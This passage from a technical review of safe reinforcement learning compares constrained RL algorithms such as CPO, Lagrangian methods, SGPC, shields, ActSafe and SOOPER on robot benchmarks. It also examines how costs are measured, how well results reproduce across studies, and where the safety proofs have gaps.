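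The cost rate has weaknesses, some of which Ray and colleagues acknowledge. In a very long run, a dangerous start may barely raise the cost rate. A robot whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 also has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, although half of its policies break the constraint. The cost regret that Milosevic, Müller and Scherf used for C-TRPO would distinguish the two robots, because it adds up only the excess over the limit. But it ignores unsafe events within the limit, so it is best to report both measures.

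Papers often report neither. Three comparisons from 2026, described below, tabulate final return and final cost but no cost rate. One of them, by Belouadah and colleagues, measures how often policies break the limit, but defines this frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when the robot has learned least. Their counts still show that a policy can finish within the limit after breaking it many times. On a goal-reaching task, PPO with a learned multiplier finished at a cost of 22.0, under the limit of 25, after about 112 violations in a run of 500 training rounds.

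### The 2019 result

Ray and colleagues trained CPO and two Lagrangian methods (PPO and TRPO, each with a learned multiplier) on all 18 tasks, with three seeds per task. The table gives averages relative to PPO without a constraint. "Violation" is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit were 25 and PPO ended at a cost of 125, a score of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84.

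| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost, while CPO removed about 40% of it. CPO also caused more than twice as many unsafe events during training, which its per-update guarantee was meant to control. Ray and colleagues note that these results contradict the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues. They infer that approximation errors kept CPO over the cost limit, and that these tasks are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO.

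The 2019 version of CPO left out the cost shaping that had provided a safety margin in the 2017 experiments. It also learned from fewer episodes per batch, with 30 in a 30,000-step batch for Point or Car, compared with about 200 for the ant in 2017. Random layouts also make the cost vary more between episodes. These differences probably account for some of the excess cost, but runs with a learned multiplier used the same small batches.

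If CPO's surrogate regularly underestimates how much an update will raise the cost, CPO can settle at a level above the limit, where each correction only cancels the latest error. A multiplier removes this persistent error because it keeps a running total of constraint violations, although the running total also makes it oscillate.

The Lagrangian methods were safer partly because they did less. On the Doggo tasks, their returns were 0% and 5% of PPO's, so they had learned almost nothing about the task. CPO earned 55% of PPO's return on these tasks but ended with a larger excess than unconstrained PPO. Its excess was about 30% smaller than that of TRPO, the algorithm it is built on. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that meets the limit above any policy that breaks it, so a robot that meets the limit by standing still ranks above one that walks but breaks it with 26 contacts.

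### Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and GUARD

Most recent papers use Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. It includes navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym and adds running robots with a speed limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the running tasks as assigning a cost of 1 to each step on which the robot exceeds a set speed, such as 2.62 for the ant or 0.74 for the one-legged hopper. A cost limit of 25 allows the robot to exceed that speed on 2.5% of steps. Staying under a speed limit is an easier safety problem than navigation because the robot controls its own speed and faces no moving hazards.

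OmniSafe, also from Ji and colleagues, is a library of algorithms. Belouadah and colleagues used it to run every method they tested, and Liu and colleagues took all but one of their baselines from it. Sharing code removes one source of disagreement between the two studies, but a mistake in the library would affect both.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is another benchmark built on Safety Gym. It adds robots such as drones, arms and humanoids, tasks such as chasing and defending, and more kinds of constraint. All eight algorithms, including CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, share the same TRPO code, training procedure and network of two 64-unit layers, so differences in their results should come from how each one handles the constraints. *GUARD* includes only algorithms that learn from the current policy's data.

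### Results from 2026

Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 algorithms for 10 million steps with five seeds each. The table shows return, then cost, for four of their nine tasks, with "over" marking a cost above 25. The first three tasks have a speed limit, and in the fourth the Point robot must reach goals among hazards.

| Algorithm | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | Point, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
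| CPO | 3,056 / 19.6 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 1,639 / 28.1 over | 22.6 / 26.9 over |
| PCPO | 1,729 / 18.5 | 4,706 / 14.7 | 1,113 / 22.5 | 19.8 / 27.1 over |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 / 24.3 | 6,415 / 25.5 over | 607 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PPO with PID | 3,190 / 25.3 over | 6,417 / 26.4 over | 1,579 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 25.1 over |
| C-TRPO | 3,043 / 18.0 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 6,497 / 18.0 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

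CPO looks much better here than it did in 2019, partly because the tasks are easier. Its costs in the table exceed the limit by at most about 3, and its returns are close to those of PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks and far higher on the hopper. Belouadah and colleagues did not include Doggo. On a button-pressing task with the car robot, CPO's cost rose to 33.3, compared with 25.8 for PPO-Lagrangian.

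PCPO earned less reward than CPO on all four tasks, by 12% to 43%. Its designers had reported the opposite, but they used a much smaller trust region, which favours PCPO. Here both algorithms had a trust region of 0.01.

The other two studies trained for less time and concentrated on off-policy algorithms such as SAC, TD3 and MPO, which store old experience and learn from it repeatedly. CPO, by contrast, discards its data after each update. Ray and colleagues had suggested studying off-policy algorithms because an algorithm that discards its data can keep learning from accidents only if new ones occur.

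Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the cost budget with a probability of survival. A step with violation $c$ multiplies its own reward and the discount on everything afterwards by

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

At the final setting of $\lambda = 0.9$, a violation of size 1 reduces the present and future reward to 41% of its original value. The robot keeps running, but it learns as if it might have been stopped. AS-SAC is the version of this idea built on SAC.

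Liu and colleagues keep the cost limit and the multiplier but add a guide, SGPC. During each policy update, it tries small random changes to the robot's action and uses the safety critic to find a nearby action with less predicted excess cost. A second multiplier pulls the policy towards that action. This multiplier never falls, unlike an ordinary one, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the limit again. The guide affects only training and does not change the actions the robot carries out.

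Milosevic and colleagues trained for 1 million steps. Liu and colleagues trained for 1 million steps on the ant and hopper and 3 million on the humanoid and the Point robot.

| Study | Algorithm | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | Point, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milosevic and colleagues | CPO | 1,522 / 20.0 | 881 / 7.2 | 1,115 / 18.8 | 8.2 / 32.8 over |
| | C-TRPO | 1,634 / 22.3 | 857 / 6.3 | 1,364 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 28.8 over |
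| | MPO with PID | 543 / 33.7 over | 2,500 / 1.1 | 1,269 / 76.7 over | 12.9 / 29.5 over |
| | AS-SAC | 2,779 / 0.4 | 5,549 / 0.0 | 681 / 3.5 | 25.6 / 57.6 over |
| Liu and colleagues | CPO | 2,369 / 35.2 over | 5,393 / 1.7 | 1,105 / 61.1 over | 7.1 / 19.4 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,331 / 22.1 | 5,974 / 0.5 | 932 / 17.1 | 20.6 / 21.3 |
| | TD3-Lagrangian | 2,540 / 20.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 over | 1,096 / 72.9 over | 23.5 / 24.1 |
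| | SAC-SGPC | 2,886 / 7.0 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 25.6 / 12.6 |

SAC-SGPC met the limit on all eight tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, usually by a wide margin. The survival method did well on running tasks and badly on most navigation tasks. It does not track the remaining budget, so its costs tended to be near zero or far over 25. On the task with the car robot and buttons, AS-SAC's cost was 311. When Milosevic and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.005 on that task, the return was 11.3 and the cost was 232. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, both were zero.

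On the Point robot's goal task, extra training had reduced AS-SAC's cost from 57.6 to 23.3 after 3 million steps, but its return had also fallen, from 25.6 to 18.1.

### Why the same algorithm gets different scores

All three studies tested CPO with the same nominal cost limit and five seeds. On the hopper, its final cost was 28.1, 18.8 and 61.1 in the three studies. On the ant, CPO was safe in one of the two studies that stopped at 1 million steps and unsafe in the other. These differences between studies are larger than most of the differences between algorithms within one study.

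Five seeds are too few to describe an algorithm that occasionally fails outright. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 195 for SAC-Lagrangian on the half-cheetah, with a standard deviation of 389. Four runs with a cost near zero and a fifth that broke the speed limit on about 975 of every 1,000 steps would produce almost exactly these figures, though no single run would have a cost near 195.

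The choice of average also affects the comparison. Belouadah and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues report interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarter of the results. This makes rankings steadier, but one catastrophic run in five would barely change the average. Liu and colleagues report ordinary means, which may be one reason CPO looks more dangerous in their tables. The ordinary mean seems better for a safety benchmark, and the worst run should appear beside it.

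All three studies introduce a new method, and none tuned the rival methods as carefully as its own. Belouadah and colleagues chose CSPO's main parameter separately for running (0.85) and navigation (0.3). Liu and colleagues left the baselines at OmniSafe's defaults unless they state otherwise, but for SGPC they set the number of random actions to try according to the type of task. On the hopper, SAC-SGPC's cost was 4.0 with the 16 actions they chose, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. They conclude that the number matters little. The differences look more like chance than a trend, but if so, chance also affected the 4.0 in the main comparison.

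Short training runs favour off-policy algorithms, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Milosevic and colleagues list the best published result after 10 million steps for each of their tasks. For the ant, that result is a return of 3,297 at a cost of 23.6, which is better than any result in their own 1-million-step comparison. Short runs are the relevant test when experience is hard to collect, as on a real robot, but it usually isn't in a simulator.

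Studies that use the same task name may not have run the same task. With the Point robot and buttons, every method except CPO and CUP in the study by Liu and colleagues had a return of at least 29, while the best of 12 algorithms in the study by Belouadah and colleagues reached 10. Liu and colleagues describe this task as having gremlins and wrong buttons to avoid, but do not mention the hazards that Ray and colleagues included. If the hazards were missing, the higher returns come from an easier layout.

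All three studies define the usual constraint on discounted cost and train with $\gamma = 0.99$, but they report undiscounted totals per episode. A robot with 25 contacts spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost return of about 2.5, so a discounted limit of 25 would allow nearly 250 contacts. The reported costs cluster around 25, which suggests that most of the programs compare the undiscounted total with the limit. That is the sensible reading of the task, but CPO's bound covers discounted cost, so it does not apply to the totals in these tables.

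Finally, every score here comes from a simulator, unlike the wheeled-robot test by Kim and Oh.

### Rankings that hold across studies

On navigation tasks, a learned multiplier usually ends with a lower cost than CPO. Ray and colleagues found this on average across 18 tasks, Belouadah and colleagues on all four of their navigation tasks, and Liu and colleagues on two of three, if SAC-Lagrangian is counted as the learned-multiplier method. The reward comparison varies by study. The multiplier earned much less reward than CPO in Ray and colleagues' 2019 study and a similar amount in Belouadah and colleagues' study. It earned almost three times as much in Liu and colleagues' study, but there it was combined with an off-policy algorithm.

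The algorithms' ranking varies across running tasks. After 10 million steps, CPO had lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian for the ant and humanoid but a higher cost for the hopper. Results for PID control also vary. On the Point robot's goal task, its reward was 6.4 with PPO and 26.2 with SAC, so the base algorithm and the controller's gains probably matter more than the PID rule itself.

Later results have not supported PCPO's claimed advantage over CPO. PCPO's lower returns in 2026 are consistent with the doubts Zhang, Vuong and Ross raised earlier and with the zero-limit tests by Wagner and colleagues.

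The firmest result is that, seven years after Safety Gym appeared, these algorithms earn almost no return on the car robot's button task when they keep within the cost limit. Unconstrained MPO earns a return of 26 at a cost of 250. The best return within the limit was 0.7 in the study by Belouadah and colleagues, and the best published 10-million-step result that Milosevic and colleagues cite is 0.1.

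## Methods that guarantee no violations during training

On the shared benchmarks, even algorithms that finish within the cost limit often exceed it earlier in training, because they learn which actions are dangerous by taking them. To avoid this, a robot needs some reliable knowledge before training starts. Some methods use that knowledge to check each action before the robot takes it, with the aim of keeping every state safe. Others run only policies they have already certified, and usually limit each policy's expected cost.

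### Shields that use a known model

A shield is a program that replaces dangerous actions before they reach the motors. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, traces its use in reinforcement learning to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. If a system has few enough states and the designer knows how each action changes them, a program can work out in advance which actions to allow:

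1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. During training, allow only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. On each step it can keep its speed or change it by 1, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its speed. With 5 free cells ahead and a speed of 3, keeping the speed leaves 2 free cells. The robot hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, because braking would take 3 cells (2 on the next step and 1 on the step after). Step 2 removes this state, so the shield makes the robot brake one step earlier.

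If the model is exact and the robot starts in the remaining set, it never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the learned policy proposes. This guarantee holds with certainty at every time step, so it is much stronger than a limit on expected cost. However, the set is hard to compute. Even the point mass in CPO's experiments has a billion states on a coarse grid, and the equivalent computation for continuous systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

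Before each action, model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates the action followed by a simple backup controller. It allows the action only if the backup controller brings the simulated robot safely back to a small region where it can keep the robot indefinitely. MPS therefore doesn't have to compute the whole set of safe states, but it guarantees safety only if the model is exact and the system has no randomness.

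When disturbances are random, a shield can simulate many recoveries and approve the action only if all of them succeed. Certifying a failure probability below 0.0001 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulations per action. Goodall gives 46,000 for a failure probability of 0.00001, but that bound would take about 460,000.

### The safety layer: correcting one action at a time

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace the full model with a prediction of one step. They had systems such as data-centre cooling in mind, where sensors measure a safety signal $\bar{c}(s)$, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a threshold $k$. A small neural network takes the state and outputs a list of sensitivities $g(s)$, one for each part of the action. The predicted signal after action $a$ is

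$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The safety layer then finds the action closest to the policy's choice $a_\pi$ for which the predicted signal is within the threshold. If at most one constraint affects the answer, the solution has a closed form:

$$a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top a_\pi + \bar{c}(s) - k}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

For example, let the signal be minus the distance to a hazard. The robot is 0.5 metres away and must stay at least 0.4 metres away, so $\bar{c} = -0.5$ and $k = -0.4$. Its action is a forward and a sideways speed, and the signal's sensitivities to them are $g = (0.2, 0.1)$. The policy proposes $(1, -0.5)$, which would raise the signal by 0.15 and leave the robot 0.35 metres away. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.05/0.05 = 1$, so the corrected action is $(0.8, -0.6)$. The robot moves forward more slowly and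 sideways faster, and if the prediction is right, it ends exactly 0.4 metres away.

With several constraints, the program calculates $\lambda$ for each and corrects only for the constraint with the largest value. This is reasonable when one hazard is much closer than the others, but in a narrow gap the correction for one wall could push the robot into the other. The formula also does not account for the motors' limits, so it may require more braking than they can deliver.

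Momentum is a more basic problem. The robot approaching the wall at speed 3 would pass a one-step check with 5 free cells ahead, but one step later no correction could prevent a collision. The linear prediction also has no constant term, so the predicted change in the signal is zero whenever the action is zero. That is correct if the action sets the robot's speed, but a spaceship keeps drifting with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues compensate with a safety margin. In their corridor task, where the walls are 1 unit apart, the layer starts correcting 0.05 units from each wall.

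The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks, two in which the agent sets a ball's velocity and two in which it controls a spaceship's thrust. The agent was trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and with the layer it had no violations in ten training runs per task. When the agent was instead penalized for approaching the boundary, many episodes still ended in a violation at all six margins tried. The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. Without it, crashes kept ending episodes before the agent found any reward.

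This record covers the evaluation episode after each training episode, so it does not directly count violations during DDPG's exploration. Before DDPG training, the network had to learn its sensitivities from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the agent broke a constraint, so violations could occur before the count began. Dalal and colleagues prove that the formula solves the correction problem under the linear model, but not that the real system stays safe. The safety layer is therefore an approximation, though it worked very well on these tasks.

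### Shielding with a model learned during training

Goodall combines the multi-step check of MPS with a model that improves as the robot learns. The model is a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical method that predicts an average and a margin of error for each input. The margin is small near recorded data and large far from it. Before each action, the shield takes the following steps:

1. It predicts the state after the policy's proposed action and then after each of up to $N$ steps of the backup controller.
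2. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, with a size that depends on the model's uncertainty.
3. It approves the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in an invariant set, a region that the robot never leaves under the backup controller.
4. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller.

An approved action always comes with a predicted way back, so the robot can follow that route if the shield rejects the next action. With an allowed failure probability $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, the promise is

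$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{every state in the episode is safe}\right) \ge 1 - \sum_t \epsilon_t$$

For 1,000 steps and $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$, the bound is 90%. This guarantee holds only if the GP's confidence intervals are valid, which has failure probability $\delta$. It also requires smooth dynamics, nearly Gaussian predictions, and a backup controller with a known invariant set. Computing that set usually requires a model of the dynamics, so the method needs some of the knowledge it is supposed to learn.

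The proof also has a gap. It sizes the ellipsoids with the formula for a single variable, which gives 3.7 standard deviations for $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$. An ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.2% of the distribution for a cart-pole, which has four state variables, and about 76% for a hopping robot, which has eleven. The chance of crossing any one flat boundary is still at most 0.0001 at each predicted step. But the safe region has several boundaries and a recovery takes many steps, so the stated bound does not follow.

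The analytic prediction makes the check much faster. In a timing test with a 20-step recovery, it took 1.7 seconds, while simulating 5,000 recoveries took 35.6 seconds. The table shows the average return and the reported probability of staying safe at the end of training. DMPS, an extension of MPS, is given the exact dynamics, and its tests did not include noise or disturbances.

| Task | GP shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
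|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9, 100% | 20.2, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

On the obstacle task, the GP shield was safer than CPO and had a higher return. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return but was never safe. On the cart-pole, the shield removed a 2% risk, but its return was about 80% lower than CPO's. The perfect safety on the hopper means little because the shield overrode the policy at every step, so the robot received its 1,000 points for staying upright without using anything it had learned.

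These figures also exclude the start of training, when the GP had too little data to give reliable margins of error. Goodall reports temporary violations in that period. The method therefore guarantees safety only once the model is well calibrated, and in the experiments the robot had to collect some of the calibration data without that guarantee.

### Growing a set of certified policies

The second approach certifies whole policies. The designer supplies at least one policy known to meet the cost limit, and the algorithm certifies others as it learns more about the system. *ACTSAFE*, by As and colleagues, does this with a GP model of the dynamics. Let $\mathcal{M}_n$ be the set of models that fit the data after $n$ episodes. The worst-case cost of a policy is

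$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_C(\pi, f)$$

where $J_C(\pi, f)$ is the policy's expected cost if $f$ is the true dynamics. The algorithm adds a policy $\pi$ to the safe set if the set already contains some $\pi'$ with

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

The distance $D$ is an upper bound on how much the expected cost can differ between two policies. If a certified policy has a worst-case cost of 18 and the limit is 25, every policy within a distance of 7 is also safe. As the robot collects data, the worst-case cost might fall to 15, and the algorithm can then certify policies within a distance of 10.

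If a high-reward route lies beyond a stretch of floor with no reward, a robot that only maximises reward might never explore that stretch and collect the data needed to certify the route. ActSafe therefore starts with an expansion phase that ignores reward. In each episode of this phase, it runs the certified policy with the greatest total uncertainty about the dynamics. After this phase, it maximises reward within the enlarged set of certified policies.

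The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy the robot runs meets the limit on expected cost. A policy can meet this limit and still allow unsafe events, so the guarantee is weaker than that of a shield. The theorem also guarantees that, after enough episodes, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best policy that the safe set can grow to include.

To prove this, As and colleagues assume an initial safe policy, Gaussian noise, and smooth dynamics and costs. They also assume that the dynamics belong to a class of functions for which a GP's margins of error are provably valid.

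The distance rule is extremely conservative. For episodes of $T$ steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, $D$ grows roughly as $T^2 L/\sigma$ times the difference between the two policies' actions, where $L$ measures how strongly actions affect the next state and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $T = 1{,}000$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a slack of 5 allows the actions to differ by only $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The number of episodes needed for a near-optimal policy includes a factor of $T^6$, which is $10^{18}$ here.

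The practical version drops the distance rule and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within the limit. This is still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models. Some of the accepted policies can be too far from the starting one for the distance rule to reach, although As and colleagues describe them as a subset of the original safe set.

### Log-barrier updates

Even with a correct worst-case cost, the program has to search for a better policy without stepping over the limit. ActSafe uses LBSGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), which Usmanova and colleagues published in 2024. It maximises

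$$J(\theta) + \eta \log\left(d - J_C(\theta)\right)$$

The logarithm of the slack $m = d - J_C$ falls towards minus infinity as the cost $J_C$ approaches the limit $d$. With reward gradient $g$ and cost gradient $b$, the update direction is $g - (\eta/m)\,b$, so the cost gradient gets more weight as the slack shrinks.

In the earlier two-parameter example, $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = (1, 0)$. Let $\eta = 0.01$. With a slack of 0.05, the direction is $(0.4, 0.8)$. With a slack of 0.01, it is $(-0.4, 0.8)$, so the policy moves away from the limit while still improving the second parameter. The first component of the direction is zero at a slack of about 0.017, so the final policy stays slightly inside the limit, unlike with C-TRPO's barrier.

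A barrier alone can't stop a long step from exceeding the limit, so LBSGD also shortens each step according to the slack and a known bound on curvature. For example, it might let each step use at most half the slack. Suppose that a step $(x, y)$ raises the cost by $x + y^2$ and the slack is 0.05. The longest step this rule allows in the direction $(0.4, 0.8)$ is about 0.05 long, a quarter of the length CPO's trust region would allow.

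If the first policy is feasible, the curvature bound is valid, and the estimates of returns, costs and gradients are unbiased, LBSGD guarantees with high probability that every later policy is also feasible. As et al. acknowledge that they cannot meet the unbiasedness condition with neural networks. However, many more episodes were unsafe when they replaced LBSGD with LAMBDA's Lagrangian update, so the barrier helped even though the guarantee did not apply.

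### ActSafe's experiments

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with GPs on a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6, and the cost limit was zero, which in this case bans unsafe events. ActSafe incurred no cost on either task. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration algorithm without constraints, though both learned to earn more reward than ActSafe. Even with GPs, the implementation only approximated the theory, because it estimated the worst case from a sample of simulated trajectories and enforced the limit with a large penalty.

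For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions differed. They compared ActSafe with CPO, LAMBDA and a version of SafeDreamer on the Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 25 per episode and ten training runs. ActSafe broke the limit much less than the others on every task and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The paper shows these results only as curves and gives no table of violations.

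All the algorithms began with 200,000 steps of data collection (4% of training, or 200 full episodes) in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. This phase was more than three times as long as Safe SLAC's random phase, and As and colleagues compare it to collecting data under supervision. Because of it, the image-based results show safety only after a warm-up, whereas the theorem covers every episode from the first.

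A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the robot trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to a version with different motors and floor friction. The transfer was not always safe when the algorithm lacked LBSGD and the allowance for model uncertainty. In tasks with rare rewards, the expansion phase helped ActSafe earn far more than a version that pursued only reward. ActSafe exceeded the limit once in these tasks.

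### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the initial safe policy throughout training. Their algorithm, SOOPER, calls it the prior policy. It may come from a simulator or old data, and it can be slow as long as it is safe. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come. It takes the learned policy's action $a_t$ only if

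$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost already incurred, and $Q_n$ is the estimated cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the prior policy. SOOPER makes this estimate cautious by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty at each predicted step. If the condition fails, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 17. The model predicts a further cost of 6 if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalty is 3. The total of 26 is over the limit, so the robot follows the prior policy instead. After more training, the penalty might be 1, which would bring the total to 24 and allow the robot to take the learned policy's action.

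Training takes place mostly inside the learned model, where the robot can safely simulate dangerous behaviour. A simulated episode ends as soon as the condition fails, and the robot receives a conservative estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. The robot therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more reward without it. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending episodes early, the robot kept depending on the prior policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes a separate expansion phase unnecessary.

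The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every training episode has an expected discounted cost of at most $d$. The assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, and the prior policy must be safe under every model plausible at the start. The second theorem limits regret, the total reward lost compared with always running the best feasible policy. Over $N$ episodes, regret grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. ActSafe has no comparable bound during learning, since its expansion phase can perform arbitrarily badly.

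### A gap in SOOPER's safety rule

The rule counts costs that occurred but not risks the robot took and survived. Suppose a robot drives along a ledge with a 1% chance per step of falling into a ditch, where it stays at a cost of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall has a discounted cost of 100. The cost limit is 2, and the prior policy would turn away from the ledge at no cost.

At every step the cost so far is zero, and one more step on the ledge has an expected cost of about 1. The rule allows that step each time, so the learned policy can keep the agent on the ledge until the agent falls. The policy's expected discounted cost is about 50, which is 25 times the limit, even though the model is perfect. The safety theorem therefore can't hold for the rule as stated.

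SOOPER would avoid this problem if it counted the expected cost of each risk when the robot took it. The expected cost of the combined behaviour equals the prior policy's cost plus the discounted sum of the cost advantages of the actions taken, by the performance-difference identity behind CPO's bound. If SOOPER kept that sum within $d$ minus the prior policy's cost, the expected cost would stay within the limit. On the ledge, this rule would allow two steps.

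The gap matters most when accidents are rare and severe. If costs arrive in small amounts, as with brief hazard contacts, the running total rises before much harm has occurred and the fallback starts in time. That may be why the gap did not show up in the experiments.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics and then continued training under the right ones. On five tasks with five training runs each, SOOPER was the only algorithm whose highest measured cost stayed within the limit on every task. The comparison included CRPO, SAILR (an earlier algorithm that also uses a backup policy) and a primal-dual method with a learned multiplier. All started from the same prior policies. SOOPER earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that met the limit. The paper reports the other methods' costs only in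 graphs.

It also met the limit on a cart-pole task with camera images and on a navigation task where the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps. Adding random errors of up to 0.25 to motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, did not cause violations, although such errors break the theory's assumption about noise.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The program sent 60 commands per second and had to handle delays in the motors and in the cameras that tracked the car. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward during training. The measured cost, averaged over five runs, stayed within the limit throughout.

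In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, about ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit. These tests are good evidence that a real machine can improve while staying within a cost limit. But no other algorithm ran on the car, so the tests do not show how many violations SOOPER prevented. The results are also averages over five runs, which could hide a violation in one of them.

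### What remains when neural networks replace Gaussian processes

The table shows what happens to the main assumptions of ActSafe and SOOPER in their larger experiments.

| Assumption | In the theory | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting policy | The designer supplies it | Still possible, though ActSafe's image-based tests used an unprotected warm-up |
| Smooth dynamics with known constants | Assumed | The dynamics may be smooth, but the constants are unknown |
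| Calibrated uncertainty | A theorem gives valid margins of error | Differences between several networks replace the margins, without a theorem |
| Large enough uncertainty penalty | A formula sets its weight | The designer chooses the weight |

Losing calibration is the most serious problem. Several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake about a state the robot has never visited. Their predictions then agree, so the measured uncertainty is low and the algorithm certifies a dangerous policy. Designers can check calibration on recorded data, but this is weak evidence of calibration in unexplored states.

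The penalty weight that SOOPER's theory requires would be too large to use. For a nine-dimensional state, $\gamma = 0.99$, noise of 0.1 and a confidence factor of 2, the formula gives a weight of about 7,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 per step would then add about 790 to the predicted cost, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The prior policy would therefore always stay in control. A smaller weight lets the robot learn, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

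Goodall's shield works with any neural network as the policy, because the check depends only on the GP and the backup controller. However, the GP requires a lot of computation when the state has more than about 20 numbers, and the humanoid's state in CPO's experiments has 102.

### What theory proves for tabular and linear CMDPs

For a CMDP with a small table of states, researchers have proved zero-violation guarantees without assuming smooth dynamics. Bura and colleagues (2022) introduced an algorithm called DOPE that starts from a known safe policy. It estimates costs pessimistically and rewards optimistically, and it runs the safe policy until the data certify something better. With high probability, every policy meets the expected-cost limit, and over $K$ episodes the regret is of order

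$$|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, this expression averages 2 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.2 over a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the billion-state grid of the point mass, it says nothing useful.

Linear CMDPs remove the dependence on the number of states. In this setting, the designer knows a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ for each state and action, and the reward, cost and transition probabilities are all linear in these features:

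$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad c(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top u, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s')$$

The algorithm has to learn $w$, $u$ and $\mu$. Because different states share features, an experience in one state also provides information about others.

In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Kitamura and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm can meet the expected-cost limit in every episode with high probability, while its regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Earlier algorithms for linear CMDPs either exceeded the limit during learning or needed exponential computing time. The new algorithm still needs a safe starting policy and fixed features that represent the CMDP exactly. A neural network learns its features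 during training, so the theorem doesn't cover the policies in the robot experiments.

### One task under three methods

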